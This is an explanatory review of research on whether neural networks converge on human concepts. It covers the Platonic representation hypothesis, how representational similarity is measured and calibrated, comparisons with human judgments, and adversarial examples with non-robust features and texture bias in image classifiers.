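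Huh and colleagues also suggest that the shared representation might be simple because the fundamental laws of nature seem to be simple. This gives little reason to expect human concepts in particular, since concepts like "chair" and "Tuesday" aren't part of those laws. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts the structure of proteins, or only keeps a car in its lane, may do better with shortcuts specific to its task.

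### What the idealised learner recovers

To make the hypothesis precise, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised learner in an idealised world. The learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. It represents each observation *a* as a list of numbers, *f(a)*. In the best solution, the similarity of two lists follows this equation:

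$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

The left side multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, so it is large when the lists are alike. *P(a)* is how often *a* occurs overall, *P(a | b)* is how often it occurs near *b*, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If umbrellas appear at 2% of all moments but at 16% of moments near rain, the ratio is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. If umbrellas were unrelated to rain, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

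In the idealised world, every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, either of which identifies the event. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. A learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only text will therefore arrive at the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover cases where one description fits many images, as "a dog on a beach" does. They also point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that learners with different inputs would agree only to the extent that those inputs carry the same information.

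They also tested the idea on colour. They computed similarities from the colours that occur together in photographs, and compared them with the similarities in language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the similarities in CIELAB, the model of human colour perception that Zaslavsky and colleagues used in their study of colour names. The networks therefore resembled people as well as each other, although nobody had trained them to judge colours as people do. But human vision had already shaped the photographs, because ordinary cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three types of colour receptor in human eyes.

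Even a perfect match would show only that the similarities are the same, not that the concepts are. The equation determines how close a robin is to a sparrow and to a bat, but not which animals count as birds. It also doesn't determine which units carry the information, because rotating all the lists in the same way changes every entry without changing any similarity.

*Reality and Practice*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes a related objection. It accepts that networks are converging and that comparing similarities describes this well. But it argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between observations and how often they occur together, so Plato's ideal reality is an optional addition. It instead offers a reading based on the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the members of a category to relatives who resemble one another in overlapping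 ways without all sharing one feature. On this reading, people's shared activities, within physical limits, connect pictures with words, and networks converge on the pattern of those activities at a particular time.

If that is right, the concept that learners converge on can change over time. "Phone" used to occur alongside desks and cords, and now it occurs alongside pockets and cameras. A network trained on today's data would match today's concept because both reflect current habits, so the match is no evidence that the concept is the best one available.

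*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis also lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. This is a version of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of an animal's brain is active when the animal sees a horse, but also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The activity might stand for horses and sometimes be wrong, or stand for horses-or-cows-at-night and always be right. The classifier that relied on snow raises the same question about wolves. Finding a similar representation in a second network doesn't settle the question, because that network may have learned from the same snowy photographs. The paper suggests that a better account would look at how a system uses a representation in a task, which is close to Freiesleben's test of functional role.

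### Hard tasks leave few solutions

Neuroscientists developed a similar argument to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble parts of the visual cortex. Yamins calls it the contravariance principle in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems*. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so a network and a brain that can both do a harder task are more likely to work in similar ways. For example, many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Rosa Cao and Yamins developed the principle further in 2024, and Huh and colleagues cite it as an earlier version of their argument from many tasks.

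Yamins treats the expectation that brains resemble optimal networks as a useful source of hypotheses, not a law of nature. He points out that very deep networks and shallower ones with more complicated layers reach about the same accuracy on ImageNet, so even a hard task can have several quite different solutions. Evolution may also have stopped short of the best solution.

He also expects the approach to work best when networks are only just large enough for their task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to agree more. Spare capacity allows more varied solutions, so Huh and colleagues' prediction holds only if the preference for simplicity is strong enough to offset this.

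Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. A small example shows the idea. Suppose a network with a single input *x* and two ReLU units computes this function:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The graph of *y* is flat up to 0, has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and has a slope of 2 after that. Each unit can put only one bend in the graph, so any network that computes *y* with two such units must have one that switches on at 0 and another that switches on at 1. In this case, the outputs reveal the internal workings. But a network with two spare units could have both of them switch on at 5 and cancel each other out, and its outputs would be the same.

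Yamins and Nayebi proved a much more general result of this kind for networks with many layers. If two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match up to a linear transformation, then their earlier layers almost always match too, down to the individual units. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing an exception. Outputs therefore constrain internal workings, but only in networks without redundant units.

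Nobody has shown that real networks or brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks may use most of the units in a layer, since language models keep improving as they grow. They speculate that evolution made brains minimal to save energy. They leave both questions to future research, as well as whether training favours the rare exceptions.

Even if real networks are minimal, these theorems only compare solutions to the same task. Two minimal networks that both learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background would match each other perfectly, but neither would have the human concept of a wolf. To apply the result to people, we would have to find a hard task that human brains and the network both solve, producing the same outputs. Labelling photographs is at most a small part of what brains evolved to do.

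### Data made by people

When networks do agree with people, a simpler explanation than optimality is that people made the training data as well as the labels. They photograph things that interest them, usually centered in the frame, and write about the same things. Wikipedia, ImageNet and the text of the web are different samples of what people produce. A vision model and a language model might therefore both acquire the concept "car" simply because people photograph cars and write about them.

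This explanation covers bad concepts as well as good ones. To predict the next sentence of an astrology column, a language model needs the concept "Scorpio", including the traits astrologers attribute to people born in early November. The concept is very useful for predicting what astrologers write, even though it carries almost no information about those people.

Huh and colleagues also mention the influence of researchers, who often try to build systems that think and perform like people and who favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Networks might therefore resemble one another, and us, even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

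Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must narrow down what a word could refer to before they hear it, because they learn new words from only a handful of examples. This is good evidence that children don't get all their categories from language. It is weaker evidence that neural networks will learn the same categories, because a baby has the same kind of brain and senses as the people who invented the words.

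Defenders of convergence can also reply that the human influence would shrink if a system learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as from photographs and text. Critics answer that people choose where to point the satellites, and that medical scans reflect the categories doctors use. They add that physics uses different theories at different scales, which don't always fit together, so even a system with data about everything might not end up with a single set of concepts.

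The point about instruments seems weaker to the extent that nature determines what they record. How proteins fold, for example, doesn't depend on people's decision to study them. If a network discovers regularities in such data, human habits are a poor explanation for them. But people may have no concepts for those regularities. Broader data would make convergence more impressive without making convergence on human concepts more likely.

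### Convergence that depends on circumstances

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest view that appeared in May 2026, compares learning to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both have to move quickly through water. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like either. On this view, learners develop similar concepts if they have similar data and are under similar pressures, but may develop different ones if their data, pressures or designs differ.

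Some of these pressures affect almost every learner. For example, storing information takes resources, so most learners benefit from compressing it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that arithmetic and the concept of a solid object will be very widespread, even among aliens. Aliens would probably share our concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

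One objection is that this explanation isn't an alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wings evolved several times because of the physics of flight, so the structure of the world explains the similarity between the animals. That is fair for wings, but physics doesn't determine which animals need to fly. Similarly, a network that only labels photographs may have no use for many of the concepts people need to cook, trade or keep promises.

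Most of the evidence from current networks fits both hypotheses, because these networks learn from similar human data by similar methods. An experiment by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan comes closer to separating the effects of data and design. Barely visible changes to a picture of an apple can make an ordinary image classifier label it a toaster. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. The changes that fooled these classifiers tended to make sense to people. For example, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud look like snow. Ordinary classifiers learn from human data too, so such data alone doesn't guarantee human concepts. A design choice as small as showing a network each picture at several resolutions can affect whether it acquires them.

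## How far the representations of networks and people agree when measured

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items and compare how each arranges them. They can't match activations one for one, because the third unit in one network has no particular connection with the third unit in another, and one network may have ten times as many units. If both networks place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "jellyfish", they agree to that extent, whatever their individual activations are. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky called this measuring "the similarity of similarities".

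### A local measure and a global one

Suppose a vision network receives pictures of five things and a language network receives their names. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each network represent each item as a single number, its position on a line.

| Item | Vision network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 2 | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 0 |
| truck | 8 | 9 |
| car | 9 | 8 |

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. It counts how many of an item's *k* closest neighbours are the same in both networks, divides by *k*, and averages over all *n* items:

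$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

*N<sub>A</sub>(i)* is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in network A, and *N<sub>B</sub>(i)* is the corresponding set for network B. With *k* = 1, the networks differ only on the dog, whose closest neighbour is the wolf in the vision network and the cat in the language network. The other four items have the same closest neighbour in both, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

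A score means little without *k* and *n*, because two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here. With *k* = 2 the score is again 0.8, but the chance level rises to 0.5. With *k* = 4 every item is a neighbour of every other, so any two networks score 1.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a global measure. For each network it takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of items, centred by subtracting averages, and calculates how close the two tables *K* and *L* are to being proportional:

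$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

When each item has only one number, linear CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns, which is 0.70 in the example. If both networks placed the two vehicles 100 steps further from the animals, CKA would rise above 0.99, because the gap between animals and vehicles would account for nearly all the variation. The neighbour score would stay at 0.8, because the networks would still differ on the dog.

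### The measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues measured similarity mainly by mutual nearest neighbours. They took 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and data, and grouped them by how well each could be reused for new visual tasks. They compared how the models within each group represented photographs of places. Models that were good at many tasks resembled one another closely, while weak ones varied more.

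One comparison of vision and language models used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each vision model received the pictures, and each language model received the captions. The score for a pair of models was based on how many of an item's ten closest neighbours they shared. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. Agreement also rose with longer captions, as we would expect if short captions leave out much of what a picture contains.

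But the highest scores were only about 0.16, so on average a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten closest neighbours. Unrelated networks would share about a tenth of a neighbour among 1,024 items. The agreement is clearly above chance, but far from a single shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a major difference.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

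In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give larger models higher scores even when the models' representations have nothing in common. The first cause is width, the number of activations in the list that represents each item. If the lists consist of many random numbers, each item is similar only to itself and about equally unlike all the others. Two unrelated networks then produce almost the same table of similarities, so CKA, which compares these tables, is high.

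If two networks' activations were independent random numbers, their expected CKA would be roughly *d*/(*d* + *n* − 1), where *d* is the width of both networks and *n* is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this gives 0.16 for networks with 192 activations per item and 0.89 for networks with 8,192, which is about the range of widths in the comparison between vision and language. Real activations aren't independent random numbers, so the formula doesn't give their exact baseline, but it shows how much width alone can raise CKA. Mutual nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem because its chance level depends only on *n* and the number of neighbours, *k*.

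The second cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A single throw of a die averages 3.5, but the best of ten throws averages 5.8. Similarly, deeper networks have more layer pairs to choose from, so the best match tends to score higher by chance. In a demonstration on the paper's project page, width alone gives two unrelated representations a CKA of 0.67, and choosing the best of many layer pairs raises it to 0.825.

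To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a caption chosen at random. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width of the networks unchanged. They calculated the score again after each of many shuffles and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

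If the original score is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the corrected score is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the original score is 0.6 or less, the corrected score is zero. To correct for depth, they applied each shuffle to all the layers of a network at once, found the best match again, and set the threshold from those best matches.

They then repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and how capable the language model was fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 afterward. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A comparison of language models with video models had a similar result.

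Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement. They didn't find agreement on the distances between close neighbours either. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

This weakens the Platonic hypothesis less than it may seem to. A correlation of 0.45 still shows some relationship, and according to the project page, a small real global signal remains. The main measurements of Huh and colleagues also used the local measure, which the correction hardly changes. But the correction undermines later studies that relied on global measures, and it narrows what the evidence supports. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the measure of shared neighbours.

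### How local the surviving agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that even the local agreement is very fine-grained. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 make up about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other kind of vehicle, because there is nothing closer. Both networks can then match the photograph to the same picture even if they agree on nothing finer than "vehicle". In a much larger collection, a vision model's closest match might be another car at the same angle, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

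Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 original items but searching for their neighbours in larger collections. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10), the agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items, which means the models shared about one in a hundred of these neighbours. This is still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million.

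Some drop is expected, because agreeing on ten items out of millions is harder than agreeing on ten out of a thousand. However, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest collection, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

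To test whether the captions had left out details that a vision model responds to, Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They compared the networks' full rankings of distances between photographs, a method called representational similarity analysis. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then only 51% to 58% of that between vision models. With CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest contrasts, the figure was 83% to 92%.

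They also checked whether the upward trend continues in newer language models. Across 55 models, it partly continued when they ranked the models by how well each predicts text or completes everyday descriptions. It didn't continue when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores worse than a simple average would have. But they kept the vision models fixed, so agreement might rise again with better ones.

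Broad agreement still matters for the claim about human concepts, because people use the concepts "car" and "animal", and two networks could have failed to share even these. But people also know which cars are alike for a buyer, a mechanic or a child, and shared broad categories give no reason to expect networks to agree about these finer similarities.

### How the original authors responded

Brbić's team contacted the original authors before publishing, and in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) she called their response "very constructive". She didn't say which of the findings they accept. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, for openly discussing their disagreements.

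In January 2026, before Gröger and colleagues published their correction, Isola acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that no single paper could settle the matter, because researchers can choose any pictures and sentences for the comparison. He found cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they don't, since "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four original authors and later co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks they are wrong, and pointed out that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

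Isola's preference for concentrating on the cases that agree makes sense for someone looking for a general law. It is less suitable for estimating how much a typical network has in common with another network or with people, because it leads to overestimates.

### Comparing networks with people

Two networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so we need separate evidence that networks learn human concepts. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven separately trained models of the forces between atoms. Although each had its own internal coordinates, the same periodic organisation of the chemical elements appeared in all of them. Chemists found periodic patterns in the elements long before anyone trained such a network, so this is a good candidate for rediscovery. But physics determines this pattern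 unusually firmly, so the result tells us little about everyday concepts such as "chair".

Psychologists often show people pictures of three everyday objects and ask which is the odd one out. Researchers can give a network the same task by finding the two pictures it represents most similarly and counting the third as its answer. Using such data, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's choices. Its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but did worse on things like sports equipment.

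Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a linear transformation, which stretches and recombines a network's activations, made the network's choices much more like people's. A transformation fitted to one set of human judgments also helped on others. The networks apparently contained much of the information people use but gave it different weight. This gives more support to the idea that human concepts can be found somewhere in a network than to the idea that the network is organised around them.

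Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined what such scores reflect. They used many odd-one-out choices from people and from the image classifier VGG-16 to infer a small set of dimensions that would explain each set of choices. Most of the dimensions for people concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a food, while visual properties such as shape and colour were much more prominent for the network.

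Many of VGG-16's dimensions seemed easy to interpret when Mahner and colleagues examined them in isolation. But when they compared these directly with the human dimensions, they found substantial differences, even between dimensions that seemed to represent the same concept. A researcher who looks only at the pictures that score highest on a dimension could easily give it a human name and miss the pictures on which the network and human dimensions differ. VGG-16 dates from 2014, so the balance between appearance and meaning may be different in newer models.

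In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues found a related mismatch in more recent vision models. People organise things at several levels (a beagle is a dog, an animal and a living thing), and the models didn't capture all these levels well. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, had it make the same kind of choices about many new pictures, and trained other vision models to match those choices.

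The retrained models agreed better with people, including on new judgments that covered several levels of abstraction. They also did better on a range of other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is some of the best evidence that human concepts are useful for prediction, since a more human organisation helped the models with tasks beyond imitating people. But it counts against the rediscovery premise, because ordinary training hadn't produced that organisation. People also designed the tasks, which may have favoured a human organisation.

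### Whether better networks are more human

If good performance led to human concepts, better networks should resemble people more. Early comparisons with the brain supported this prediction. Huh and colleagues cite 2014 work by Yamins and others that linked how well a network recognises objects to how well it matches activity in the visual cortex.

More recent results are mixed. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting the neurons' activity. Abdülkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf later studied how the match changes as models and datasets grow. Larger models kept getting closer to primate behaviour, but their match with neural activity levelled off.

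In 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues got a more favourable result with DINOv3, a family of vision models. They varied the models' size, amount of training and type of training images, and compared the models with recordings of human brain activity. All three factors affected the match, and the largest models trained on the images most like what people see matched the brain best.

These studies use different networks, species and measures, so they don't contradict one another outright. Gröger and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of similarity measure can change which network looks most like the brain. Many studies also fit a regression from a network's activations to neural activity, which can inflate the result for a wide network because it has so many activations to fit with. Still, better performance doesn't make networks steadily more human in every respect. Shani and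 colleagues' work on words supports this, since they found that larger language models didn't match English speakers' categories better than smaller ones.

### Older evidence: transfer learning and concept vectors

Before researchers had these measures, the main evidence for general concepts was transfer learning, which Freiesleben cites and which means reusing a trained network for a new task. Engineers typically keep the network's early layers, replace the last layer and train the new one on data from that task. For example, a network trained on everyday photographs can help classify medical scans.

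In 2015, according to Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected part of a network trained on objects to part of one trained on places, using only a simple learned layer in between, and the combination still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. That limits what we can conclude about human concepts, since early layers mostly respond to things like edges, and concepts such as "wheel" and "bird" would have to come later. The connecting layer can also reorganise the activations, so the two networks need not have arranged them in the same way.

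In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors, a way to look for a chosen human concept in a network. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, we collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both sets through the network, and record the activations in one layer. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the activations from the striped pictures.

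The next step tests whether moving in this direction would affect the answer. For each picture of a zebra, with activations *a*, we calculate:

$$S = \nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

Here *h* is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into a score for "zebra", and ∇*h* describes how that score responds to small changes in each activation. If *S* is positive, a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. If *S* is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the test result is 0.9. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random pictures and discarded concepts whose results didn't differ reliably from 0.5.

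Testing whether a direction affects the network's output goes beyond similarity scores, but the direction may not stand for the concept the researcher has in mind. Suppose she collects pictures of basketballs, most of them orange. The classifier can separate them from the random pictures by colour, so the vector she labels "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. It would still pass the statistical test if orange affects the output. She could add pumpkins and traffic cones to the comparison pictures and include basketballs in other colours, but she can only rule out confounds she has thought of.

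Width is a problem here too, because with 1,000 activations per picture and only 100 pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss. A boundary is therefore evidence of a concept only if it also sorts new pictures correctly. Even then, it shows only that the network's activations contain the information, and the network may not use the concept as one of its own categories.

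### Similar geometry and different concepts

The same kind of confound can affect any comparison of similarities. Suppose a collection contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. One network gives each picture a 1 for a cow and a 0 for a camel, while another gives it a 1 for grass and a 0 for sand. Their tables of similarities are identical, so their CKA is 1, and shuffling the pairs wouldn't reveal a problem because the correspondence is real. The difference would show up only if the collection included a picture such as a cow on a beach.

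The correction for width and depth doesn't help with this, and the project page lists the choice of test data among the things calibration doesn't fix. A larger collection is more likely to include unusual pictures, but if cows are usually on grass in the world, they will usually be on grass in the collection too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore holds that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation stands for.

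A low score can also mislead. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks still worked alike even though their internal representations didn't match. For example, two networks might both recognise cows by their shape, but one might also record the weather in so much detail that the similarities between its representations of different images look quite unlike the other's. To find out whether either network uses the concept of a cow, a researcher would have to change what it has recorded about the animal, but not about the grass, and see whether its answer changes.

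## Predictive features that people do not use

A small change to a picture can change a network's answer even when people see no difference. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. For example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of a photograph that a network had labelled "panda". It still looked like a panda to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

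An attacker who knows a network's weights can find these changes by calculating how the score for "gibbon" responds to each pixel, nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeating this while keeping the total change below a fixed limit. Each pixel changes only slightly, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, so the effects add up.

Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all human concepts and no others. That seems slightly too strong, because a network could have the concept of a panda and still be bad at recognising pandas. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes how an adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and they even give the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' initial suspicion that networks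 had memorised accidental noise in their training pictures, because we wouldn't expect networks that had each memorised different noise to agree.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label. By a feature they mean any quantity that can be calculated from a picture, such as how furry it looks. If the two possible labels are *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

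$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the limit Δ allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose cats have the label 1 and dogs −1, and that every feature is 1 or −1 on an unaltered picture. Ear shape agrees with the label on 90% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint pattern in the fur agrees on 95%, so its usefulness is 0.9. Now suppose an attacker can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 but the fur feature by 2. The ear feature's usefulness falls only to 0.7, while the fur feature's falls to −1.1, so it predicts the wrong animal. Ordinary training involves no attacker, so the fur pattern is the better feature to learn.

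To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features would predict the labels. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they then picked a class at random, altered the picture until the classifier assigned it to that class, and made that class the new label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". If spread evenly across the picture, the alterations would change each colour value by less than 1% of its range, so a person would see clear pictures with nonsensical labels.

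A new network trained from scratch on these pictures got 63.3% right when tested on ordinary pictures with the correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a second version, the new labels followed a rule, so that every dog was labeled "frog", every cat was labeled "deer", and so on. A network that learned from these pictures to recognize dogs by the features people use would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get every test picture wrong. The network trained on them got 43.7% right. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine groups.

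| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

As a control, they altered the CIFAR-10 pictures using a classifier trained to resist attacks, which seldom changes its answers in response to such small alterations. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with labels that followed the rule. In the second case, the network applied the false rule to 65.5% of the test pictures, compared with only 16.2% under the original procedure, so it had learned from what people can see. Because 25.2% is still above chance, traces of visible features may account for part of the original 63.3% accuracy with random labels. They are a much less likely explanation for the original 43.7% with rule-based labels, because the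 visible content of every picture in that training set pointed to the wrong answer.

Different networks also seem to converge on the same features, as Huh and colleagues predict, but these are features that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures. The types that learned the most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

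Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on these features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. To get such explanations, we would have to build human preferences into training.

### What it costs to do without them

If the features people use were close to optimal for prediction, a network could ignore the others with little loss of accuracy. Training a network to resist adversarial attacks pushes it toward robust features, which people are more likely to recognise. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%, almost doubling the number of errors. But such training also needs more data to work well, so the missing features may not explain the whole drop.

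In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with five types of medical image. On tissue slides, a network trained only on mislabelled images scored 59%, where guessing would give 11%. An ordinary network scored 89%, and one trained to resist attacks scored 76%.

This order reversed when Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images. The ordinary network then scored 25% and the resistant one 46%. On retinal scans, the ordinary network led by 83% to 73% on the original images but trailed by 28% to 61% on the degraded ones. The resistant network did better on degraded images in every dataset except the pneumonia one.

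Whether human features are good ones depends partly on how much conditions change. People have to recognise things in fog, at dusk and from far away, so features that still work in those conditions may be close to the best available to them. A network tested on pictures much like its training pictures can do well without such features. The near-optimality premise could therefore be true of people even if ordinary training leads networks to other features. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial degradation, on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the effect might differ in size for full-size scans from another hospital.

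The disadvantage may extend beyond degraded pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of ordinary, unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images.

### Other explanations of the same results

An adversarial example isn't always evidence of a hidden predictive feature. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

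The predictive features may also be less general than the first experiments suggested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features were of little use for methods that learn from pictures without labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image, while robust features transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore regard the non-robust features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels. If so, a network that has to do more than assign labels might rely on them less, though the label-free networks in the study were still easy to fool.

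Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation of adversarial examples that better fits the claim that networks learn human concepts. Networks seem to store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. An attacker could then activate the feature for "gibbon" by slightly activating many unrelated features that overlap with it. The network's concept of a gibbon might therefore be the same as ours, even though unrelated features can easily activate it.

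In small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. An indirect measure suggested that such training also reduces overlap in a real image network. They think their theory can also explain the mislabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This explanation is still theoretical, because their experiments tested only the link between overlap and vulnerability.

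### Texture and shape

Networks use some features that people can see but don't rely on much. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested networks with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. A standard network's top answer for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a score of 63.9%. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people go by shape about 95% of the time in this test, while standard networks go by texture in 70–80% of trials.

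The usual score for this test is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives this formula, which excludes answers that match neither. A network that names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 10 and something else in 60 therefore scores 0.75, the same as one that names the shape in 75 and the texture in 25.

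Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found other problems with the original experiment. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

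Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Smoothing away texture left a standard network with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which preserves texture but destroys local shape, left it with only 28%. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the same shuffling, and a network with the standard network's design but more modern training kept 62%.

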